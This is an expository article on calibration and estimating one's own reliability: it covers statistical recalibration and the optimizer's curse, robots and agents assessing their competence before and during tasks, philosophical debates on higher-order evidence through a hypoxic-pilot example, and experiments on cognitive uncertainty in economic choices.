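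Increasing corrections never give a higher report a lower value, so they cross each threshold only once. A modeller can efficiently measure the possible gain from these corrections, and from corrections that cross each threshold a limited number of times.

The result for increasing corrections supports isotonic regression, which practitioners have used for decades. With enough data, it produces a single correction that is about as good, for every utility function, as the best increasing correction for that function. Two plants with different repair costs could therefore share one corrected model. Increasing corrections include the usual Platt scaling curves, so with a large enough record there would be little reason to prefer Platt scaling. Gopalan and colleagues give similar guarantees for binning. Their results are for yes-or-no outcomes, so they do not replace Zhao and colleagues' method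 for seven skin conditions.

An increasing correction can't help much when a model ranks its cases in the wrong order. In Hartline and colleagues' example, where it never rained when the forecast was 50.01% and always rained when it was 49.99%, the best increasing correction is to report 50% every day. The walker would then be right half the time instead of never. Swapping the two forecasts would make her right every day, but a swap isn't an increasing correction.

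Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the reports instead. The noise hides the difference between 50.01% and 49.99%, so the walker again does about as well as she would with a constant 50%. If a forecast's distance to calibration is *ε*, suitable noise brings both its ECE and its CDL down to a constant times √*ε*. They prove that no correction of this kind can guarantee a better rate. So a forecaster facing an opponent can't match Hu and Wu's direct method by making the forecasts smooth first and correcting them later.

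### The optimizer's curse

So far the staff have known the value of each action in each state and been uncertain only about the probabilities. A model that also has to estimate these values will tend to choose actions whose values it has overestimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate this in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is unbiased, but the analyst picks the highest, and the highest of three standard normal draws averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The chosen alternative is therefore worth about 0.85 less than its estimate on average. If the plant had three repair methods, each worth 60, and its estimates had a standard error of 10, the method with the highest estimate would appear to be worth about 68.5 on average. With 30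 such methods, the figure would be about 80.

When one alternative really is better, the analyst more often picks it on merit, and the disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives these figures:

| Gap between the true values, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
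|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The paper's original figure for a gap of 1 was 0.22, so even an analyst who usually chooses correctly should expect more disappointment than that figure implied.

An unbiased estimate is therefore different from a calibrated one. Estimates are unbiased if those made for a given true value average out to that value. They are calibrated if the true values behind a given estimate average out to that estimate. The theorem about piles of pumps requires calibration, because a chooser sees the estimate and not the true value.

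Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to AI models, uses a standard formula for this. Let *μ* be the average value of options of this kind, *τ* the standard deviation of their true values, and *s* the standard error of the estimate. The adjusted value is

*μ* + *b* × (estimate − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

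Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. A precise estimate hardly moves and a noisy one moves a long way. Suppose repair methods are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 20:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | *b* | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 10 | 0.8 | 74 |
| New | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 60 |

Shrinkage reverses the choice here. If both estimates had the same standard error and the same prior, shrinkage would lower the winner's expected value but would not change which method won.

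Shrinkage works for the same reason that calibration does. If the prior is right, the true values of all methods with a given estimate and standard error average out to the adjusted value. Choosing methods by their estimates can't introduce a bias, because the adjustment already accounts for them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the statistically significant results, the raw estimates were too high on average, but the shrunken ones were not. However, the researchers gave the method the same prior that generated the data, which nobody could do in practice.

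Analysts can estimate the prior from the spread of the options themselves, which is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of another early paper on the problem, recalls that both papers used this method. In *SAGE*, each round of testing promoted the instruction with the largest measured improvement, and the winners' gains totaled 29.4%. *SAGE* calls this figure optimistically biased and shrinks each gain substantially, because the noise in the measurements was larger than the estimated spread of the true improvements. With only a few options, or options of very different kinds, the prior is a guess. If it is too generous, some of the curse remains, and if it is too strict, the chooser may pass over an exceptional option.

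How much to adjust also depends on the purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for estimating the winner's value accurately differs from the best one for keeping regret low. A manager preparing a budget needs an accurate estimate, while one who only has to pick a repair method needs low regret.

Another approach is to use past results to calibrate the estimates separately for each chosen action. Suppose the model has recommended 200 repairs at an average predicted value of 70, and they turned out to be worth 55 on average. The staff can subtract 15 from its predictions for future repairs of this kind. This requires no prior, and it corrects for the optimizer's curse because the record contains only repairs that the model chose. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm works in much the same way, by averaging the errors within each action's region. The optimizer's curse could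 explain the excess losses in their skin-lesion test, but so could an overconfident network.

After the correction, a repair with a predicted value of 50 is worth only 35, and the model will recommend replacement instead. The repairs it still recommends are a different group, so the staff have to check the average again. The record also has no results for the actions the model rejected, so the staff may never discover that the model underrates one of them.

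## Estimating the chance of success before starting

A record of past repairs shows how far to trust a model's estimates for repairs of the same kind, but it helps less when a robot is about to repair a pump in a plant where the robot has never worked. Before the staff let the robot open the pump's casing, they need an estimate of how likely it is to succeed at this job.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines competence as how well an agent can achieve the outcomes an evaluator's standard requires, on a particular task and in a particular context. The evaluator might be a user, a designer or a company with a written policy. A robot might be competent to change a seal but not a bearing, or to work in a clean workshop but not in a flooded basement. "This robot is 85% reliable" therefore means little without the task, context and standard.

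A learner that maximizes expected utility takes the best action on its list, even if every action on it is bad. Suppose the robot can repair pumps but not replace them, and knows two repair methods. Because it botches 15% of minor faults, the better method is worth 36, as calculated earlier, and the other is worth 20. The robot is right to prefer the better method, but it shouldn't start, because having the staff replace the pump is worth 40. Maximizing expected utility would give the right answer if the robot's list included "leave this to the staff" with the correct value.

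The staff may also care about something other than the average, such as whether at least nine in ten repairs succeed. The robot would fall well short of that requirement, because it succeeds on only 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of pumps.

### Five reasons a delivery might fail

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework by Israelsen and colleagues, is mainly for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. The model lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. In their example, a self-driving truck delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human supervisor who doesn't know how the planning software works has to decide whether to send the truck out.

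The framework divides the truck's confidence into five factors:

| Factor | What it covers | A reason for low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How well the plan is likely to turn out | Every road to the destination passes the gang |
| Solver quality | How good a plan the software can find, given its model | The software had too little computing time |
| Model quality | How well the model's predictions match reality | The gang is faster than the model assumes |
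| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the software is solving the task the user meant | The supervisor wants to save fuel, which the rewards ignore |
| Past experience | How this truck and others have done on similar tasks | The truck has failed on these roads before |

They give worked calculations for only the first two.

### Outcome assessment

The software simulates the whole delivery many times and adds up the reward in each run. In the basic version of the example, each step on the road subtracts 100, capture subtracts 1,000 and arrival adds 1,000. The standard is a total reward of zero, so the truck must arrive within about ten steps and avoid the gang.

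Let *G* be the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, counting runs that fall short as zero. Let *L* be the average shortfall, counting the other runs as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

(*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*),

which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose that 45 of 100 simulated runs end with a reward of 600, and that the gang catches the truck in the other 55, for a reward of −1,300. Then *G* is 270, *L* is 715 and the score is −0.45.

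Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the best possible plan for one typical delivery. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, so the score was negative. No other plan could have done better on average under that model, so the negative score was due to the road layout and the starting positions. They also compared three road networks. A planner that only looked for the best plan would have found one for each network, but the truck's chances differed. On the first, the truck could not escape. On the second, it had some chance but few routes, and the score was still low. The third had several escape routes and a much higher score.

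The score is positive whenever the average reward beats the standard, however many runs fail, because *G* − *L* always equals the average reward minus the standard. It is therefore not a probability. Suppose one robot beats its standard by 20 on 95% of jobs and misses it by 380 on the rest, while another beats it by 100 half the time and misses it by 100 otherwise. Both score zero. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and describe a variant that counts only how often runs meet the standard. If the chance of success is *P*, the variant equals 2*P* − 1, which is 0.9 for the first robot and 0 for the second. The staff could convert that figure directly into a competence estimate.

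### Solver quality

On a large road network, the software may not have time to find the best plan, so it looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Solver quality compares the rewards from the resulting plan with those from a "trusted" solver that has more time and computing power. The score depends on how different the two sets of rewards are and which has the higher average. It also accounts for the range of rewards across many tasks, so that a trivial difference doesn't look serious. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the two solvers do equally well.

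To avoid running the trusted solver before every delivery, Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 random road networks, then trained neural networks to predict the average and spread of its rewards on a new road network.

In a separate test, the researchers ran the solvers directly. On a network with 13 intersections, a solver that looked six moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than the trusted solver, which looked 25 ahead, so a planner competent on the small map was not competent on the large one. A solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the large map, better than those that looked somewhat further. They suggest that looking a little way ahead made the truck wait, which reduced its reward.

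The supervisor needs both scores. On the easiest of the three networks, a plan that the software hadn't finished computing had an outcome score of −1. This was an accurate forecast for that plan, but a supervisor who saw only the −1 might blame the roads and cancel a delivery that more computing time would have made possible.

### Why the other three factors are hard

The first two factors assume that the model suits the real task. The other three depend on whether it does, which simulation inside the model cannot show.

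Engineers can assess the model by testing how well its predictions fit the logs of past deliveries. But the truck has no logs for roads it has never driven on, where the supervisor most needs the estimate. Finding suitable tests is also still an open problem when the model is a neural network or simulator instead of an explicit table of probabilities.

To align with the user's intent, a model must have rewards that match the user's preferences, and it must include everything the user cares about. Existing methods for inferring preferences could help check the rewards. Checking whether the model leaves out anything the user cares about is much harder, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that does this. A good measure would also have to give the same score to any two models that describe the same task equally well in different terms.

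Past experience can include facts that the model can't represent. If fuel becomes expensive, for example, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush instead. Another company's bread truck may already have encountered this, but someone would have to decide how far its experience applies to doughnut deliveries.

The truck results also come entirely from simulation. The model that produces the outcome score also determines how each simulated delivery ends, so these tests can't show whether the score would be accurate for a real truck.

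### Reassessing during the task

Even a good estimate can go out of date once the task begins. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, describe a robot that reassesses its chances when its observations differ from its predictions. Before starting, the robot simulates the task and stores the probabilities of what it should observe at each step. During the task, it uses these to calculate a "surprise index" for each observation, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one it observed. If the index falls to a chosen threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new confidence.

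Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 70% to seeing no craters, 20% to one, 7% to two and 3% to three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, which is above a threshold of 0.05, so it carries on. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, so it reassesses. A pleasant surprise can also trigger a reassessment, which may then raise the robot's confidence. Even if the model is right, the index for a continuous measurement will fall below the threshold 5% of the time, but such a false alarm only uses some computing time.

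Conlon and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. Craters could damage the robot, and dust interfered with its sensors and movements. Except in a comparison group that chose at random, the robot headed for the destination where its confidence was highest. With fixed obstacles, robots that assessed their chances only at the start did as well as those that could reassess, and both did better than the comparison group. When the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without telling the robots, those that could reassess made significantly more deliveries than either other group. Each group made 100 attempts in each setting. In a second test, confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

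The conditions were favourable because the robot's model was exactly right about everything except where the obstacles were. A robot with a more serious error in its model could notice the surprise, simulate again and get another wrong answer. The researchers also didn't compare the trigger with reassessment at regular intervals. Their results support reassessing, but they don't show that the surprise index is the best way to decide when to do it.

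### Robots that cannot simulate the task

Many learned robot policies have no explicit model of the world for running simulations. For example, a vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position into movements. It learns by imitating recorded demonstrations and has no built-in way to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

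Disagreement between policies is one possible warning sign. Engineers train two or more policies separately on the same demonstrations and compare their outputs. The policies should behave alike where there are many relevant demonstrations, but may behave differently where there are few. The method requires extra training and computing because each added policy is another large network.

Another sign is distance from the training data. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure this distance using the numbers by which a single policy represents a situation internally. If *z* is the new situation, their score is

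*u*(*z*) = 1 − *k*ᵀ(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*k*.

Here *k* lists how similar *z* is to each situation in the demonstrations, *K* contains the similarities among those situations, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a small constant. Similarity falls from 1 to 0 as the distance grows. With only one demonstrated situation, the score is 1 − *k*²/(1 + *λ*), which is almost 0 for an identical situation, about 0.75 at a similarity of one half, and close to 1 for a distant one. The calculation uses no information about whether any attempt succeeded.

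In October 2026, Keller and colleagues compared nine uncertainty scores on ten simulated household tasks. The policy had first learned from 1,437 demonstrations, which covered only three of the ten tasks. The researchers tested it at that stage and again after ten rounds of training with additional demonstrations. They ran it three times from each of 50 starting positions per task. The table gives results for five of the scores and for a simple count of the demonstrations of each task:

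| Measure | Rank correlation with success across tasks | AUROC for failures within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two policies (velocity fields) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement between two policies (Gaussian approximation) | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Distance, measured after the policy combines its inputs | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Distance, measured near the action output | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Spread of one policy's own actions | 0.43 | about 0.5 or lower |
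| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.5 |

The correlations are averages over the two stages, with signs chosen so that higher is better. The AUROC figures are for the later stage. Two scores based on the language model's word probabilities had slightly negative correlations.

The best scores are less impressive when compared with the count. At the first stage, the policy almost always failed the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at the other three. A score could therefore do very well just by separating the tasks the policy had trained on from the rest. This would still be useful for a new task, where no count is available, but it wouldn't help much in deciding which attempts at a familiar task to allow. At the later stage, 44% of the variation in results was between repeated runs that began in the same position, which no score calculated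 before the start could predict.

In a further experiment, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and then altered the camera images or reworded the instructions. The three scores they tested now had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for failures within a task. But unfamiliar situations aren't always harmful. Mild image noise made the wrist camera's view look unfamiliar without lowering the success rate. One distance score detected several changes almost perfectly, but their effects ranged from a drop in success of less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. A policy may also fail in a familiar situation because it learned the demonstration badly. Engineers would still need a record of results to turn any of these scores into a probability of success. The comparison also covers only one kind of policy, in simulation, with three training runs.

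### From single steps to the whole task

A repair robot could estimate its chance of success by multiplying together its confidence in each step. If a repair has 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the robot is 98% confident in each, its estimated chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If the robot's only errors come from misreading the pump's model number, it could fail all 50 steps on 2% of pumps and succeed on the other 98%. If it instead got exactly one step wrong on every pump, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one, it would still succeed at each step 98% of the time, but every repair would fail. A step confidence of 98% is thus compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 0% to 98%.

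Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration that this example separates. Step calibration is ordinary calibration applied to the confidence in single steps. Trajectory calibration applies to forecasts of whether the whole task will succeed. Let *Y* be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *Rₜ* be the forecast at step *t*. Trajectory calibration requires, separately for every *t*,

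*P*(*Y* = 1 | *Rₜ* = *r*) = *r*,

among the attempts that get as far as step *t*. They prove that the first doesn't guarantee the second with a task of two steps that both depend on one coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. A confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated in both cases, and the product is 25%, which is wrong in both.

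For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A positive correlation therefore makes the simple product too low. Suppose the robot never makes a mistake on 90% of pumps, but gets each step right only 80% of the time on the other 10%, which are badly corroded. Its average success rate per step is still 98%, but it completes about 90% of repairs, not the 36% given by the simple product.

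Multiplication works if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. After nine successes, the current pump is probably not corroded, so the tenth step has a 99.7% chance of success. Simulating the whole task, as the delivery truck does, accounts for these connections automatically if the model includes them, but a model that omits corrosion would still give 36%.

Lin and colleagues tested two language models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and found positive dependence between steps. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimated the overall success rate. In chains of questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and only barely. If the product of an agent's stated confidences is much higher than its actual success rate, positive dependence can't explain the gap, and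 the stated confidences may be too high. Overconfidence and ignored dependence can also cancel out, so an accurate product doesn't show that the confidence at each step is accurate.

These calculations assume that a failed step ruins the task, but many agents can notice a mistake and try again. If the robot corrected 90% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps would end in an uncorrected mistake. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 90% of its repairs (0.998⁵⁰).

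Trajectory calibration has to hold separately at each step because early and late errors can cancel out when combined. Suppose a robot forecasts a 70% chance of success for each of 100 repairs at step 10 and each of another 100 at step 40. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second succeed, the combined success rate is 70%, even though the robot was underconfident early and overconfident late. Lin and colleagues found that pooling the stages also hid late overconfidence in real agents. They recommend reporting results by stage, with the number of attempts at each, because few attempts may last long enough to test the later forecasts.

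## How evidence of one's own unreliability should correct a judgement

A robot that estimates its competence before starting a job can avoid work it would probably do badly. Often, though, evidence of unreliability arrives after someone has already reached a conclusion. Philosophers call evidence about how well a person has reasoned higher-order evidence, to distinguish it from first-order evidence about the question itself.

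A standard example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. In the version in Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018), a pilot named Aisha wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make either yes or no 99% likely. She concludes that the answer is yes, and she has read the evidence correctly. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the sufferer still feels clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at her altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time.

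Calibrationists think that Aisha's confidence should fall to 50%. Steadfasters think it should stay at 99%, because the state of her mind has no effect on the fuel in the tank. Suppose that reaching Hawaii is worth 10, running out of fuel costs 100 and landing now is worth 0. She should then fly on only if she is more than about 91% sure that she has enough fuel, so she should land if her confidence is 50% and fly on if it is 99%.

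The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* contrasts this case with learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. The lamp gives everyone who sees the wall a reason to doubt its colour. Aisha's altitude is a reason for doubt only for her, so a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings could still trust the result.

### Matching confidence to reliability

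Roger White described the simplest calibrationist rule without endorsing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* states it, a person's confidence in her conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. If she is unsure how reliable she is, she should use the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

Reliability must be judged beforehand. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that people at his altitude are right only half the time. He argues that he has done the calculation and concluded that there is enough fuel, and that there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times he got it right. To block this argument, calibrationists add a principle called Independence, which forbids using a piece of reasoning to show that the same reasoning is correct.

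A harder problem is which answer should get the adjusted confidence. Suppose Anton and Ana examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, but only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under White's rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, and Ana is as rational as Anton. Schoenfield objects that this is too lenient, since almost any badly reasoned belief would count as rational if the person's confidence matched her expected reliability.

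Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz avoid this by attaching the 60% to whichever answer the evidence supports, and David Christensen has defended a similar view. On Sliwa and Horowitz's rule, Ana should be 60% confident in Anton's answer. But she can't know this, because if she could tell which answer the evidence supported, she wouldn't have made the mistake. Their rule is better for judging who reasoned well, while White's is the one Ana could follow.

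### Correcting each level of confidence

Sherrilyn Roush's rule uses more information than a single reliability figure. It starts from a person's calibration curve, which gives the objective probability *y* that a claim is true when she believes it with confidence *x*. For a claim *q*, the rule is

*P*(*q* | her confidence in *q* is *x*, and *q* has objective probability *y* when her confidence is *x*) = *y*.

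The argument for it relies on David Lewis's principle that a person's confidence should match what she believes the chances are. Someone who accepts that a coin lands heads 30% of the time should be 30% confident of heads. Likewise, if she feels 99% sure of a claim but accepts that such claims have a 70% chance of being true, she should be 70% confident in it. This is the statistical recalibration described earlier, except that the person applies it to herself.

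The correction lowers a learner's confidence if she tends to be overconfident and raises it if she tends to be underconfident. Her original judgement still counts, because it determines which point on the calibration curve applies.

Aisha has no such curve. A warning about altitude doesn't tell her whether she is affected, or whether affected pilots overestimate their fuel or underestimate it. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, shows how to use a warning this vague. Assume that half the pilots at this altitude get hypoxia. If Aisha is unaffected, her 99% stands. If she is affected, the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1, which averages 50%. Her confidence should therefore be

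0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%.

The correction depends on how sure she was and how likely the impairment is:

| Confidence before the warning | Chance of impairment | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 79% |
| 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 99% | 70% | 65% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | any | 50% |

This is consistent with the calibrationists' 50%, because the two versions of the story differ in their facts. In Schoenfield's version, half of the *answers* are right, whereas in Roush's, half of the *pilots* are impaired. If those pilots do no better than a coin toss, about 74.5% of all the answers in Roush's version will be right, and White's rule would then give 74.5% too.

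The 50% figure for an affected pilot is the least secure, because it comes from treating every possible error as equally likely. If hypoxia usually made pilots overestimate their fuel, that figure might be 10%, and Aisha's confidence should fall to 54.5%.

### The case for trusting sound reasoning

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's argument against lowering confidence is clearest when the evidence is conclusive. Suppose Aisha's readings logically entail that she has enough fuel. If she adds an altimeter reading, her total evidence still entails it. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, a rule that lowers her confidence requires her to be irrational. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the same problem arises with inconclusive evidence.

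Opponents of calibrationism disagree about what Aisha should think of her own reasoning. Michael Titelbaum and other steadfasters hold that she should remain sure both about the fuel and that she read the evidence correctly. In his words, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". Lasonen-Aarnio and others would let her be sure about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports being sure.

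Horowitz shows that this second position could lead to strange conclusions. Suppose Aisha flies at this altitude 20 times and checks each calculation against her beliefs about the fuel. Since those beliefs came from the calculations, she would score 20 out of 20 and conclude that the altitude had never affected her.

Still, a gap between a belief and one's view of what the evidence supports isn't always a fault. In an example from Timothy Williamson, a clock has no markings and its minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. Suppose the hand is at 20 minutes past, and an observer with ordinary eyesight should be 50% confident in 20 and 25% in each of 19 and 21. If the hand were really at 19 or 21, she should be only 25% confident in 20. Averaging over the three positions, she should estimate that the rational confidence in 20 is 37.5%, even though her own 50% is exactly right. But she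 can predict this mismatch between the rational confidence and the truth, whereas Aisha has no comparable reason to ignore the altimeter.

In a later paper, Schoenfield gives the steadfasters a different argument, based on accuracy. People who always adopt the confidence their evidence supports will be more accurate than people who retreat to 50%. The calibrationist can reply that Aisha may try to adopt the confidence her evidence supports and fail. Schoenfield therefore distinguishes the plan that would be best if carried out from the plan that is best to make. For example, someone who has to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late does better by planning to leave at 10.

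Squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, shows how much the distinction matters. It is the square of the gap between a person's confidence in a claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. The average errors for Aisha's two plans are as follows:

| Plan | If she carries it out perfectly | If she reads the evidence correctly half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Be 99% sure of what the evidence supports | 0.01 | 0.49 |
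| Be 50% sure | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, we could also end up recommending eating a sandwich before reasoning, which is not a principle of rationality. She adds that the best plan may differ from person to person. Both are problems for a general theory of rational belief, but they matter much less for a pilot deciding whether to land.

Some philosophers conclude that both sides have identified a real requirement. Christensen thinks that Aisha cannot satisfy every demand of rationality and that lowering her confidence is the best she can do. In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio allows that a pilot who ignores the warning shows a bad disposition even when the pilot's belief is correct. This concession matters for action because the decision to fly on depends on how far Aisha should rely on her reading of the gauges, which is a separate question from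 what the gauges support.

### Which past judgements count

Any reliability figure depends on which cases are counted. Aisha could count all pilots at her altitude, only experienced ones, or only her own past flights. She could also limit the count to simple fuel calculations. A narrower class is closer to her situation but contains fewer cases. Roush concedes that nobody could collect enough evidence to be certain of one person's curve for one claim in one set of circumstances.

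The conclusion itself also matters. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, charges the view with the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 flights have enough fuel, and that impaired pilots are right 60% of the time whether there is enough or not:

| | Pilot concludes "enough" | Pilot concludes "not enough" |
|---|---|---|
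| 950 flights with enough fuel | 570 | 380 |
| 50 flights without | 20 | 30 |

A pilot who concludes that she lacks fuel is right in only 30 of 410 cases, or 7%, so applying White's rule with the overall figure of 60% would leave her far too worried. A pilot who concludes that she has enough fuel is right 97% of the time, so the same rule would leave her not confident enough.

Another common objection is that White's rule discards the first-order evidence, since it would give the same 60% whether the tank held twice the fuel she needs or barely enough. Roush's rule is less vulnerable to both objections because its curve is specific to a particular claim. In one of Roush's examples, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one confidently announces $500 each. He may be as good at arithmetic as his companion, but $500 is so implausible for an ordinary dinner that his confidence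 should hardly change her judgement.

Independence limits how narrowly Aisha can define the class. If she counted only correct calculations, her reliability would be 100%, but she would have to trust today's calculation to include it, which is the cocky pilot's argument. She may narrow the class using facts such as her altitude, her training, how much fuel flights like hers usually carry and whether the calculation was long, provided she doesn't learn them from the reasoning she is judging.

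Philosophers still disagree about how much Aisha has to set aside. Elga argues that if someone challenges all of a person's moral beliefs at once, that person has too little left to judge whether those beliefs are reliable. Christensen and Katia Vavova therefore distinguish two versions of Independence. The first requires people to lower their confidence whenever they lack independent grounds for trusting themselves, which leads to scepticism about nearly everything. The second requires this only when they have independent grounds for thinking they are mistaken. Aisha has such grounds because she knows how other pilots perform at this altitude.

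### Doubting the doubt

Aisha worked out her correction at the same altitude as her fuel calculation, so perhaps she should doubt the correction too. If she kept applying the 50% discount to each new answer, her confidence would fall from 74.5% to 62%, then to 56%, and eventually toward 50%.

But that would count one warning many times. Suppose she is unsure that half of pilots are affected, and thinks the share is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. Her confidence should be 84% in the first case and 65% in the second, so the average is still 74.5%. Uncertainty about a reliability figure doesn't lower confidence further unless it changes the average.

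Lasonen-Aarnio raises a deeper regress about the rules. Suppose a rule such as "believe what your evidence entails" has an exception for people who may be impaired. Evidence could also cast doubt on this amended rule, which would then need another exception. Ranking the rules doesn't help, because someone could doubt the ranking. If the series ends with a rule that no doubt can override, she asks why the original rule couldn't have had that status.

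Elga responds to the regress by arguing that a person's most basic methods have to be exempt from their own doubts. Christensen argues that people should follow the correct rule even when they have reason to doubt it. On his view, a person may sometimes have to hold beliefs that she suspects are irrational, which calibrationists usually count as a drawback. Neither answer fully explains why the regress should stop where calibrationists stop it. The regress does show that no rule can protect a reasoner against doubts about everything at once.

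Aisha's doubt is narrower, and she can get outside help with it. If a reading from an oxygen sensor on her finger lowered the estimated chance of impairment from 50% to 5%, Roush's formula would bring her confidence back to 97%, and with the utilities given earlier she could fly on. Ground control could also repeat the calculation.

### How people act on doubt about their own choices

Economists have measured a related kind of doubt in ordinary decisions. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, define cognitive uncertainty as a person's doubt about which decision maximizes her own expected utility. That decision is the one that is best given the evidence she has when she decides, whether or not it turns out best.

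Their online experiments had more than 3,000 participants. In one task, people stated how much a lottery was worth to them, then gave the percentage chance that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around their answer. In another, they estimated a probability from evidence, then gave the chance that the correct answer by Bayes' rule lay within a two-percentage-point window around their estimate. People reported some doubt in over 80% of the lottery decisions and over 90% of the probability estimates. Their answers to repeated questions tended to vary more when they reported more doubt, which suggests that the measure reflects real inconsistency.

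The more doubtful people were, the less their answers varied with the probabilities. Their estimates moved towards 50%, so they looked too pessimistic about likely events and too optimistic about unlikely ones. In lottery decisions where people reported no doubt, the typical answer showed almost no such distortion. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for example by replacing the probabilities with algebraic expressions, both the doubt and the pull towards the middle increased.

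This looks like Roush's correction, which also moves a doubtful pilot towards 50%. In Enke and Graeber's model, a person combines a noisy sense of the best answer with a default answer near the middle, which is a reasonable response to noise. But people who sometimes answer at random would produce a similar pattern without correcting anything. Enke and Graeber leave open whether people's awareness of possible error changes their choices or only occurs alongside the noise.

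Doubt about how to use a fact can also make people less interested in learning it. In *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs*, Yang (2023) had 1,200 participants forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, and divide money between an account that tracked it and a safe one. To separate doubt about the decision from doubt about the market, Yang asked how sure they were of their choice in a similar investment when they already knew the likely returns. Investments responded more than twice as strongly to people's own forecasts in the less doubtful half as in the other half. Making the link between returns and payoffs more complicated weakened that response and reduced demand for an expert's forecast.

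It is less clear that people could improve their decisions by reconsidering whenever they feel unsure. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, respond to a study by Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors that tested whether cognitive uncertainty identifies decisions people could improve. Enke and Graeber report that Bernheim's group found two well-known oddities in choices between gambles, including an aversion to even small risks, to be less common among people who felt unsure. Participants also most often explained their doubt by saying they couldn't know what they would receive. Bernheim's group inferred that people had misunderstood the question and were reporting doubt about the outcome.

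Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and also asked what that explanation meant. In 74% of the 303 responses that ranked it first, it meant that the risk made it hard to know which option was best, and in the rest it meant that the person was unsure of the payoff. In a separate set of 948 choices between a gamble and a safe payment, people contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's possible results were more spread out. Both findings support their reading, although about a quarter of the responses fitted the rival one.

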